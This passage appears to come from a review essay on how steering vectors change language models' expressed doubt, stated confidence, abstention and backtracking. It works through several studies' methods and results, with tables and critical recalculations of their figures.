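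Ji and colleagues also extracted the vector a second way. Language models had rated doubt both when building the vector and when testing it, so the test might have missed errors in the ratings used to build it. The second method instead scored answers by their similarity to a list of doubtful phrases, using a separate model that turns text into numbers. The resulting vector was similar to the original from the middle layers onward, and it raised expressed doubt in Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. But this method doesn't answer the objection, because it still compares different questions, and its list mixes hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" with refusals such as "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry".

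Later work has shown that this contamination matters in practice. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) point out that a difference of averages can pick up any difference between the two sets of inputs, not just the intended one. They built pairs of questions from a shared template, such as one asking who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and another asking who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. Vectors from these pairs had a larger effect on how often the model abstained than vectors from two unrelated sets of questions.

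A signal about missing knowledge can produce refusals in one of the models that Ji and colleagues used. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) built a vector for Llama-3.1-8B by contrasting people and works the model knew about with ones it didn't. They did not compare hedged and unhedged answers. Across 400 matched pairs of questions, the model abstained about 45 percentage points more often when it didn't know the subject. When they replaced the value along this vector for a question about a known subject with the value from its unknown partner, abstention rose by about 40 points, or 0.89 of that difference.

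The reverse edit, which gave the unknown subjects the values from known ones, removed only 0.07 of the difference. So the signal is nearly enough to cause abstention, but the model doesn't seem to depend on it at that point, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. This also makes steering weaker evidence of how a model normally works. Ji and colleagues describe expressed doubt as "mediated by a single direction", but their experiments show only that one direction can control doubt, not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

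Che and Li did not compare their vector with the one for expressed doubt, so the overlap between them is a guess. Measuring the angle between the two vectors would be an easy first check. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers to the same question would give a cleaner vector. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) builds vectors for stated confidence this way, within single questions.

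### Later evidence that hedging and refusing overlap

Better pairs of questions may not be enough to separate the two behaviours. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories that differ by one premise. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the reader learns that it isn't in the white one. The right reply is that the pencil might be in the blue box. If another premise rules out the red box, the right reply is that the pencil is in the blue box. The story contains everything the model needs to answer, so its knowledge of the world is irrelevant.

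The researchers found 20 features that pushed the model towards "might" and "could". Features are patterns in the model's activations that a separate network has learned to pick out. The researchers tripled the strength of these 20 on stories where the model had wrongly committed to an answer even though the prompt allowed "I don't know". In 30 of 82 cases, the model switched to "I don't know". The same change barely affected its numerical confidence scores, with only one of 241 overconfident scores falling below the maximum.

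This partly supports Ji and colleagues, since a small set of features again controlled how doubtful the model sounded. It also suggests that the overlap between hedging and refusing comes partly from the model itself, not just from comparing easy questions with hard ones. But Mazzaccara and colleagues tested one small model, and in their stories "it might be" and "I don't know" are both reasonable responses to the same missing premise. That differs from a half-remembered fact, where refusing would lose an answer that hedging keeps.

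*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found separate directions for whether a model represents a maths problem as unsolvable and whether it says so, and steered along each one independently. The same approach could test whether a model's doubt about a fact and the wording of that doubt can change independently, though refusing to solve an unsolvable problem doesn't discard a correct answer, as refusing to answer a factual question can.

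Ji and colleagues tested only answers about a sentence long, and the version published in November 2025 leaves longer ones to future work. There seems to be no later test of their vector on long answers. Long answers would be harder for the method because it sets one strength for each question and adds the vector at every token. A biography might include a birthplace that the model is very likely to get right and a date that it could easily get wrong, and the method would apply the same strength to both. The entropy measure would also work less well, since two long answers almost always differ in some detail, as the replies about the Grand National did.

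## Steering stated confidence and the decision to answer

Ji and colleagues' vector for hedging also produced refusals, perhaps because they built it by comparing easy questions with hard ones. Numerical confidence scores allow a cleaner comparison, since a model can give a high or low score for the same question depending on the surrounding wording. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used this variation to build a vector for stated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three prompts.

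| Prompt | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Answer only | A step-by-step solution and a final answer |
| Confidence only | A score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to solve the problem, without solving it |
| Both | The score first, then the solution |

To build the vector, they gave the model each problem eleven times with the confidence-only prompt, once unchanged and ten times with an added note. One note described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another described it as a capable problem solver. For each problem, they averaged the activations for versions that got a confidence score above 75 and subtracted the average for versions that got a score below 25. They then averaged these differences over all the problems that had both kinds of score. Because each subtraction compares versions of the same problem, the problem's difficulty cancels out.

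The notes don't cancel out, though. The two sides differ in prompt framing, although Miao and Ungar write that the design controls for it. Most of the notes urge caution, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the note. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious, which could affect more than the score.

They added the vector at every token the model wrote. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three-quarters as long as the average activation vector at that layer, which is a very large change. The table shows average stated confidence with the confidence-only prompt.

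| Model and questions | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH (competition problems) | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 17.8 | 48.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral, MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 34.5 | 56.2 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 45.5 | 60.6 | 67.8 |

The pattern was the same on two other question sets. Miao and Ungar report no test with random vectors, but a random vector would be unlikely to raise the score when added and lower it when subtracted in every model and question set. A vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on general knowledge, moving Llama's average on TriviaQA from 6.0 at one extreme to 76.5 at the other.

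The unsteered scores vary more between runs than they should. Without steering, Llama averages 48.1 on TriviaQA in the main runs but 24.2 in the runs with the mathematics vector, even though a vector has no effect at zero strength. Some other setting must have differed, and the paper doesn't explain which.

### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

Miao and Ungar also trained a linear probe to predict from Qwen's activations how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The activations came from the answer-only prompt, which doesn't mention confidence. At one layer, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share of correct answers. A second probe predicted the score Qwen stated under the confidence-only prompt.

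The weights of each probe form a direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions would typically give about 0.02, so the probes' directions are close to unrelated.

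Comparing two single directions could miss a broader overlap, so the appendix compares sets of ten. Removing the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten most useful for predicting confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%, so at some layers accuracy and confidence are far from completely separate.

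A second comparison used differences between average activations instead of probe weights. One direction ran from low-confidence to high-confidence cases, and the other from low-accuracy to high-accuracy cases. With the confidence-only prompt, their cosine similarity peaked at +0.26 in layer 21. When Qwen was prompted for both a score and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63 in layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence.

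That name may be misleading. They say they always take activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written a score or any reasoning. The request to solve the problem might reverse the relationship, but written reasoning could not. The reversal could also come from the mix of questions. When Qwen has to do both tasks, it may give higher scores to the problems it usually gets wrong. Many of the same questions would then be in both the high-confidence and low-accuracy groups, and the two directions would point opposite ways even if the model represented confidence as before.

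### Steering the score while the model solves the problem

When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was both solving the problem and giving a score, accuracy fell further the more they shifted the score. This is the paper's most relevant observation on whether tone affects claims, but they report it in only one sentence.

They give no accuracy figures for this in the main text or the appendix. The loss could be two points or forty, and it isn't clear whether raising confidence did as much harm as lowering it. They also don't compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length, which might also have spoiled many solutions with pushes as large as those in the table above.

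Steering could have harmed the solution in two ways. The prompt requires the score first, so the model solves the problem with a number such as 15 or 99 already in the text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found that accuracy fell when an answer opened with a claim to be 0% or 100% sure, so the number alone might affect accuracy. The vector could also disturb the solution directly, because it changes the activations at every token the model writes.

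Researchers could separate the vector's direct effect on accuracy from the effect of the written score by switching the vector off once the model has written the score. If accuracy still fell, the score would be a likely cause, though stored activations from the steered tokens could also contribute. Typing the same score into an unsteered reply would test the effect of the score alone.

Given the cosine of −0.63, raising confidence may also push the activations towards those typical of wrong answers. If so, lowering confidence should make the model more accurate, but Miao and Ungar mention no such gain.

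A confidence vector could harm accuracy even if it is nearly orthogonal to the accuracy direction. The accuracy probe finds a direction that predicts whether the model will succeed, but the model may store the numbers and intermediate results in the solution along many other directions, and the confidence vector could overlap with any of those.

Adding a confidence vector can weaken other information even if the vector is orthogonal to it, because these models rescale their activations to a standard size before each step of computation. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first carrying information about the solution and the second carrying confidence. Activations of (3, 4) have length 5, so rescaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0, 4) before rescaling gives (3, 8), which has a length of about 8.5 and rescales to (0.35, 0.94). The number carrying information about the solution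 is now more than 40% smaller than it would have been without the added vector. Later layers also combine directions in nonlinear ways, so changing one can alter how the model uses another.

### Answering in one pass and rating in another

Miao and Ungar's remedy is to run the model twice. In one pass, the model solves the problem without being steered. In the other, they steer it as it states its confidence without solving the problem.

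The accuracy probe's prediction is the target score. If the probe predicts a 30% chance of success, the method uses the steering strength that produced an average score of 30 on earlier questions. The final score is the average across 50 steered statements.

They measured the result with expected calibration error. Cases are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The figures below are for MATH, in percentage points.

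| Model | Stated confidence without steering | SteerConf | Two-pass steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to seven-fold improvement, but their figures give 3.4-fold for Qwen and 10.6-fold for Mistral. SteerConf, which combines answers from five prompts, made Llama's calibration much worse.

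In the two-pass method, steering can't change the answers, because the steered pass doesn't produce any. The method therefore doesn't show that a model can solve a problem normally while its confidence is being steered up or down. The probe has already estimated the chance of success, and a program could print that number directly. The paper doesn't compare this with steering, so the vector may add nothing to calibration.

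Because the model states the score before it answers, the score also reflects its chance of getting the question right, rather than whether a particular answer is right. If a model gets a problem right in 30 of 50 attempts, a well-calibrated score is 60 for all 50, including the 20 wrong ones.

### How a threshold raises accuracy without changing any answer

A model that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. The simplest rule is to answer only when internal confidence is above a threshold.

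Suppose a model has a preferred answer to each of 100 questions. Its internal confidence is 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.6 on 30 and 0.3 on the other 30. If it is perfectly calibrated, the three groups contain 36, 18 and 9 correct answers, or 63 in all.

| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 63 | 37 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 54 | 16 | 77% |
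| 0.8 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

Accuracy among the given answers rises from 63% to 90% only because the model answers fewer questions. Its preferred answer to each question and its confidence in that answer don't change, and the user gets 27 fewer correct answers.

Lowering every confidence value by 0.3 has the same effect on abstention as raising the threshold by 0.3, so a change in how often a model abstains can't show which of the two moved. If steering also changes some of the preferred answers, the accuracy of the given answers reflects both those changes and the effect of the threshold.

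### Steering Gemma 3 towards and away from answering

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered the decision to answer or abstain in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They took difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset and gave each one four possible answers. Gemma first had to choose one of the four. A second prompt added abstaining as a fifth option and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

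They built the vector from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly under the second prompt. In half of them, Gemma gave the best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and in the other half the two probabilities were close. They balanced the groups so that neither favoured one of the four answer positions, which reduces the risk that the vector just means "choose option 2". But because they selected the questions partly by the probability of abstaining, the vector may represent a leaning towards abstaining, the fifth option, as well as low confidence in the other four.

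The steering was much weaker than Miao and Ungar's. At full strength, the vector was 6% as long as a typical activation vector. The table shows results for 500 new questions, averaged over steering at each of eleven layers. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which Gemma abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
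| Accuracy of given answers | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | about 20% | about 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 14% | about 43% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the highest confidence setting, it gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions than at the lowest. Assuming its choices stayed the same, about half of the answers it withheld at low confidence would therefore have been right. Abstaining on two-thirds of the questions raised accuracy by only 5.5 points.

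Kumaran and colleagues don't report how often steering changed which of the four answers Gemma preferred, though they recorded the probabilities needed to work this out, even for questions on which it abstained. The accuracy figures are consistent with few changes. Gemma got 53.7% right when steering made it answer nearly every question, and 55.1% right on a larger set when it had to answer them all. But equal numbers of answers could have switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as happened in the compressed models.

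The closest evidence comes from a comparison without steering. When the second prompt replaced the first, Gemma's top choice among the four answers stayed the same on 77.5% of the questions it answered and 66.9% of those it declined. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so repeating the first prompt should have reproduced nearly every choice. The option to abstain, along with a warning to be careful, therefore seems to have changed the top choice on about a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o's top choice changed on 18%. Inviting a model to abstain can therefore change which answer it would give, as well as whether it answers.

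The researchers also estimate that 67.1% of steering's effect on abstention comes from confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma abstains when the abstain option is more probable than the best of the four answers, and the researchers measure the shift in confidence by the change in the gap between those two probabilities. A change in that gap is almost the same as a change in the decision, so it would explain much of the effect whatever the vector represented.

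In another test, they told models to answer only when their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the accuracy of the answers it gave increased by about 1.1 points for every ten-point rise in the threshold. It was more cautious than the instruction required. They estimated from a fitted model that when GPT-4o's internal confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at that threshold. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 80% sure" therefore doesn't set the same threshold in every model.

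### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) then examined what a stated confidence score measures. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The answer could no longer change, so this design separates the decision to answer from the choice of answer.

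The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on SimpleQA. The first column shows how well each kind of confidence predicted whether the model would give its answer, and the second shows how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

| Model and measure of confidence | Predicts giving the answer | Predicts being right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated score from 0 to 100 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, probability of the chosen option | 0.84 | 0.74 |
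| Gemma 4 31B, stated in words such as "likely" | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, probability of the chosen option | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, stated confidence predicted the decision to answer better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16. Option probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests of models that reason before answering.

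Stated confidence could predict the decision to answer better than it predicts correctness even if it were just a noisy estimate of being right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, that confidence determines whether it answers, but a confident answer can still be wrong. Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49.

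I think this supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. A model that wrongly judges an answer to be right will probably give it a high score and then stand by it, because both prompts show it the same answer and ask for a judgement. The remaining part of stated confidence would then predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is right. This pattern could come from a consistent mistake about correctness rather than a separate readiness to commit. In either case, a high score is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

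The same experiment gives a real example of a threshold. GPT-4o chose the right answer to 63.7% of 2,000 questions. It then had to choose whether to give each answer or abstain, under a neutral prompt and under a cautious one that added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The figures for given answers are calculated from the published abstention rates.

| | Answers given | Right answers given | Accuracy of given answers |
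|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 2,000 | about 1,274 | 63.7% |
| Neutral prompt | about 1,308 | about 913 | 69.8% |
| Cautious prompt | about 556 | about 445 | 79.9% |

Accuracy rose by 16 points between the first row and the last, although the answers themselves did not change. The user received about 830 fewer correct answers and about 610 fewer wrong ones.

Kumaran also found signs of the decision whether to abstain inside Gemma 4 31B before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A linear probe on activations from just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was −0.01. Like Miao and Ungar's probes, these show where each kind of information can be read, but not that changing one would leave the other unchanged.

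Kumaran then tested on 200 questions whether steering could change Gemma 4's decision to answer or abstain. Kumaran built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low option probabilities, then removed the part they shared from each. Steering with the stated-confidence vector towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering with the option-probability vector also changed how often it abstained.

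Gemma 4 had already chosen its answers, so steering could only change whether it gave or withheld them. Kumaran doesn't report how accurate the given answers were under steering, so it's unclear whether the extra abstentions removed mostly wrong answers. Even without steering, Gemma 4 was poor at choosing what to withhold, holding back 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones.

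## Steering confidence in models that reason at length

Reasoning models settle on an answer much later than Gemma 4 did in Kumaran's test. Before the reply that the user sees, they often write thousands of tokens of working, in which they propose an answer, check it and sometimes replace it. Doubt in the working therefore affects more than the tone, because the model usually then checks something.

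### What a "Wait" sets off

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) includes part of the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on a geometry problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model calculated the area of a quadrilateral as 624, although the problem gives it as 288. It began its next paragraph with "But" and pointed out the contradiction. It began the following one with "Wait" and considered whether the coordinates or the formula were wrong. It went on to reach the correct final answer.

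A model does another round of computation for each token it writes, so writing out a check gives it more computation to use on the problem. Vitenko notes that an earlier method, s1, makes models reason for longer by appending the word "Wait".

Most passages in which the model doubts and checks its work don't change its answer. Vitenko took 1,000 of the model's workings on mathematics problems and had it give an answer before and after each check. The model already had the right answer before 42.6% of the checks, and 97% of those left it unchanged. When the answer was wrong, the check usually left it wrong. Only 1.8% of all checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, while roughly 1.3% did the reverse. Even so, a working with 20 checks would contain 0.36 successful repairs on average, so removing all the doubt could lose some correct answers.

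In another test, on 387 questions, Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same answer at four interruptions in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Making it stop reasoning and write up a solution lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, perhaps because the write-up gave it another chance to work the problem out. An answer that looks settled may therefore still be a mistake that the model would have corrected with more reasoning.

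### Marking the points where a model could stop

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied what makes a model settle on an answer or backtrack (go back to revise or check its work). They used three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each: Olmo 3, Qwen 3, and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model (called Distill here). They sampled four workings, or traces, per question for up to 200 questions from each of five sets: AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500 (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science), and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge).

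The researchers looked for answer proposals, which are sentences that arrive at an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" is a proposal, but "Let me make sure X is the correct answer" and "Maybe the answer is X" are not. For mathematics traces, a language model listed every answer, a program tagged the sentences containing those answers, and the language model then picked the proposals from the tagged sentences. For multiple-choice questions, the program instead tagged sentences that mentioned an option's letter.

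About 89% of the sentences it picked from 60 Olmo traces were proposals, according to the researchers' own labels. It found 79% of the proposals in mathematics and 91% in multiple-choice questions. The researchers had used the same labels to refine their prompts, so it may do slightly worse on other traces. They checked by hand that it had not missed the last proposal in a trace.

Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average. This limits how often steering can change the answer. If a model would reach the same answer however often it checked, cutting the checks short will save time but won't change the answer. The true share of single-answer traces may be a little lower, because the definition leaves out tentative guesses. A model that wrote "Maybe it's 12" and later settled on 15 could count as giving only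 one answer.

### A confidence direction that also controls backtracking

After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking for the model's confidence in the answer on a scale from 0 to 9. They averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They built the confidence direction by comparing 100 proposals that had above-median confidence with 100 that had below-median confidence.

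For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals, where the model stopped, and earlier ones, where it continued. Steering with either direction at a single token changed the chance that the next word would be one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". The table shows how much that chance differed between pushing the model one way along a direction and pushing it the other way.

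| Model | Direction | Gap in probability of a backtracking word | Gap in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
| Distill | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| Distill | Commitment | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. The researchers chose the best layer and question set separately for each column, so the results in one row can come from different vectors of the same kind.

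One explanation is that the commitment direction acts mainly on the choice of the next word. When Cheng and colleagues worked out which words each direction favours in Olmo, the commitment direction separated ending the trace from continuing with words like "However" and "But". The confidence direction ran from "questionable" and "uncertain" to "flawless" and "perfected". A direction closer to an assessment of the answer could influence both the score and the next word, while one that acts only on the next word would not change the assessment.

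The confidence direction could partly represent how far the model has got in its reasoning, because confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on. The researchers tested this by matching the high- and low-confidence examples for position in the trace, and the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. They did not match the examples for difficulty. The high-confidence examples probably come from easier questions, as with Ji and colleagues' vector for hedging, so the direction may also partly represent how easy the problem is.

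### Changing the sentence instead of the activations

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether confident wording alone could make a model stop reasoning. They used earlier proposals that the model had followed with a word like "Wait". After each one, they added either a neutral sentence, "So the answer is X", or a confident one, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X". In a separate condition, they left the text unchanged and steered the last token of the proposal. The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of traces whose reasoning ended within 128 tokens. Without treatment, the share was between 3% and 12%.

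| Model | Neutral sentence added | Confident sentence added | Activations steered at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +6.2 points | +15.9 points | +10.5 points |
| Qwen 3 | +18.2 points | +27.3 points | +15.6 points |
| Distill | +23.8 points | +44.2 points | +26.2 points |

The confident sentence ended more traces than steering did in all three models. Much of that effect came from repeating the answer, since the neutral sentence did this too, but the confident wording added another 9 to 20 points. Replacing the original proposal with a confident sentence had a smaller effect than adding one.

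Steering lowered the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word such as "Wait" by 48 to 71 points, compared with 3 to 31 points for adding a confident sentence. Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that steering is the more reliable method. The added sentence was better at getting a model to stop reasoning, however, so a model can skip one "Wait" and still continue.

In the reverse experiment, which bears more directly on hedging, the researchers replaced the final proposal at the end of traces with a doubtful sentence containing the same answer, such as "Perhaps the answer is X". The share of traces that ended within 256 tokens, originally between 92% and 98%, fell by 16 to 18 points. In Qwen 3, a neutral replacement lowered it by only 3 points, so most of the drop in that model came from the doubt. The hedge did not change the answer at that moment, but in about one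 case in six it led the model to keep reasoning when it had been about to stop.

### Whether the answer changed

Rechecking an answer doesn't necessarily change it. In one GSM8K example, Distill had calculated that a lunch cost $155 and was about to state it confidently. When steered towards doubt, it gave the same figure, reread the problem, and wrote "Wait, hold on" before repeating the calculation.

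Cheng and colleagues tested how often the answer changes by continuing traces from 500 proposals while steering every new token. At the best settings for each model, steering towards confidence after earlier proposals removed about 1,300 tokens and four further proposals on average, while steering towards doubt added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals.

Few answers switched between right and wrong. Sampling again without steering switched 10 to 14 of the 500, depending on the model. Steering towards confidence switched 12 to 18, and steering towards doubt switched 14 to 22, so chance would produce most of these changes. But half of the 500 were final proposals, where the model was about to stop anyway, and the counts leave out swaps between two wrong answers.

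The effect is easier to see on questions where the model sometimes reaches a different answer. An appendix tracks wrong proposals that the model corrected in the same trace or another one, and right proposals on questions it sometimes got wrong. The table gives the combined results for the three models.

| Steering after the proposal | Wrong proposals that ended in the right answer | Right proposals that ended in a wrong answer |
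|---|---|---|
| Towards doubt | 136 of 744 (18.3%) | 73 of 652 (11.2%) |
| None | 121 of 744 (16.3%) | 58 of 652 (8.9%) |
| Towards confidence | 97 of 744 (13.0%) | 45 of 652 (6.9%) |

Steering towards doubt made the models more likely to change an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and steering towards confidence made them less likely to. Steering towards doubt gained 15 right answers and lost 15. Steering towards confidence prevented 24 repairs of wrong answers and 13 new mistakes. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 350 proposals, each of which contributed four continuations. The effect also varied between models. Steering towards confidence lowered Olmo 3's rate of repairs from 16% to 11% and its rate of new mistakes from 7% to 4%, but it hardly changed either rate in Qwen 3.

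Strong steering towards doubt caused a different kind of loss. At twice its best setting, Qwen 3 wrote about 14,000 more tokens per trace and its accuracy fell by 41 points. These traces typically reached the length limit without giving an answer. Ji and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot declines to answer when pushed too far towards doubt. A reasoning model may instead keep checking until it reaches the limit.

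### Steering from the first token

In normal use, nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered the models weakly towards confidence, either from the start of their reasoning or after 5,000 tokens. The first two columns of results show averages over the five question sets when steering began at the start.

| Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy | AIME 2026, no steering | AIME 2026, from the start | AIME 2026, after 5,000 tokens |
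|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | 80.8% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| Distill | −20.0% | −1.2 points | 63.3% | 60.8% | 58.3% |

The researchers suggest that early confidence makes a model commit to pivotal steps that it should have reconsidered. Olmo's AIME results fit this idea, since accuracy dropped five points with early steering and mostly recovered with the delay. But AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so five points is six traces out of 120, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −13.3 to +2.5 points. Distill did worse with the delay than without it. Olmo's average loss of 2.3 points over all five sets is better evidence of harm, because its interval excludes zero. The intervals for the other two models' average losses include zero.

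With the delay, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points, but the reduction in length shrank by about half or more. Part of the recovery in accuracy must come from steering less, because most traces on school mathematics problems end well before 5,000 tokens, so delayed steering rarely affected them.

### Removing doubt on easy and hard problems

VERS, the method Vitenko's paper is named after, removes doubt more forcefully. It uses one extra model to describe activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace where the model was about to express doubt, and changed the description of what came next from a check to an ordinary next step. The steering vector is the average change this made in the rebuilt activations. VERS adds the vector at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

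In Qwen3-1.7B, this removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with a phrase of doubt. The loss in performance depended on how hard the questions were.

| Questions | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 test questions | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.1 points |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

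On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change at the easiest of five difficulty levels but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On the competition problems, accuracy fell more in the larger Qwen3 models, dropping by 3.2 points with 8 billion parameters, 5.4 with 30 billion and 5.6 with 235 billion.

The obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the models lost useful checks, but steering could also have damaged their reasoning in other ways. At full strength, the vector is as long as the activations it modifies, and the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its competition traces. Vitenko's tests don't separate the two causes, though two of the controls suggest that the missing checks matter. On MATH-500, random vectors of the same strength did not lower accuracy, and they made the traces slightly longer. On the competition problems, Vitenko also tried leaving the activations alone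 and blocking the words that open doubtful paragraphs wherever VERS would have steered. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, almost as much as with VERS, although the two methods suppress doubt in quite different ways. Blocking words can disturb a model too, and in one example it made the model do its checking in Chinese.

If missing checks are the problem, steering should work better when it leaves the useful ones alone. Vitenko trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a check that repairs an answer was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. Skipping the steering wherever the probe predicted such a check preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at the same share of paragraph breaks chosen at random, and it saved fewer tokens. Useful checks are so rare that even a fairly good probe will raise many false alarms, which may be part of the reason.

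### Adding doubt

Subtracting the VERS vector adds doubt. At a quarter of full strength, it raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per trace from 28.7 to 53.2 and made the output 35% longer. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3. The model usually gets only about 55% of these questions right, so extra checking could have corrected many errors. Nearly doubling the doubt did not fix many answers, though the interval allows for a small benefit.

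At full strength, 55% of the outputs reached the length limit, compared with 0.75% normally. Vitenko reports a five-point loss in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Outputs that reach the limit count as wrong, so accuracy was at most 45%, about ten points below the usual level.

A 2025 workshop poster, Hegde's *Steering Self-Evaluation*, had reported better results. Hegde built a vector from the activations just before a model wrote something like "Wait, let me double-check" and used it to induce self-doubt. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 79.8% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 81.2% to 82.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one. In the printed example, someone buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs, and increases the house's value by 150%. The model first applied the 150% to the total cost and got a profit of $65,000. With steering, it expressed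 doubt about that step, applied the increase to the purchase price, and got the correct $70,000.

In the example, induced doubt replaces a wrong claim with a right one, but the averages are weak evidence that it usually helps. Even if Hegde used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the gains are only about 16 and 20 extra right answers, which could be chance. The poster doesn't give the sample size or confidence intervals, or explain how Hegde chose the questions. Hegde's workshop abstract says the vector works across subjects and languages but doesn't mention a gain in accuracy.

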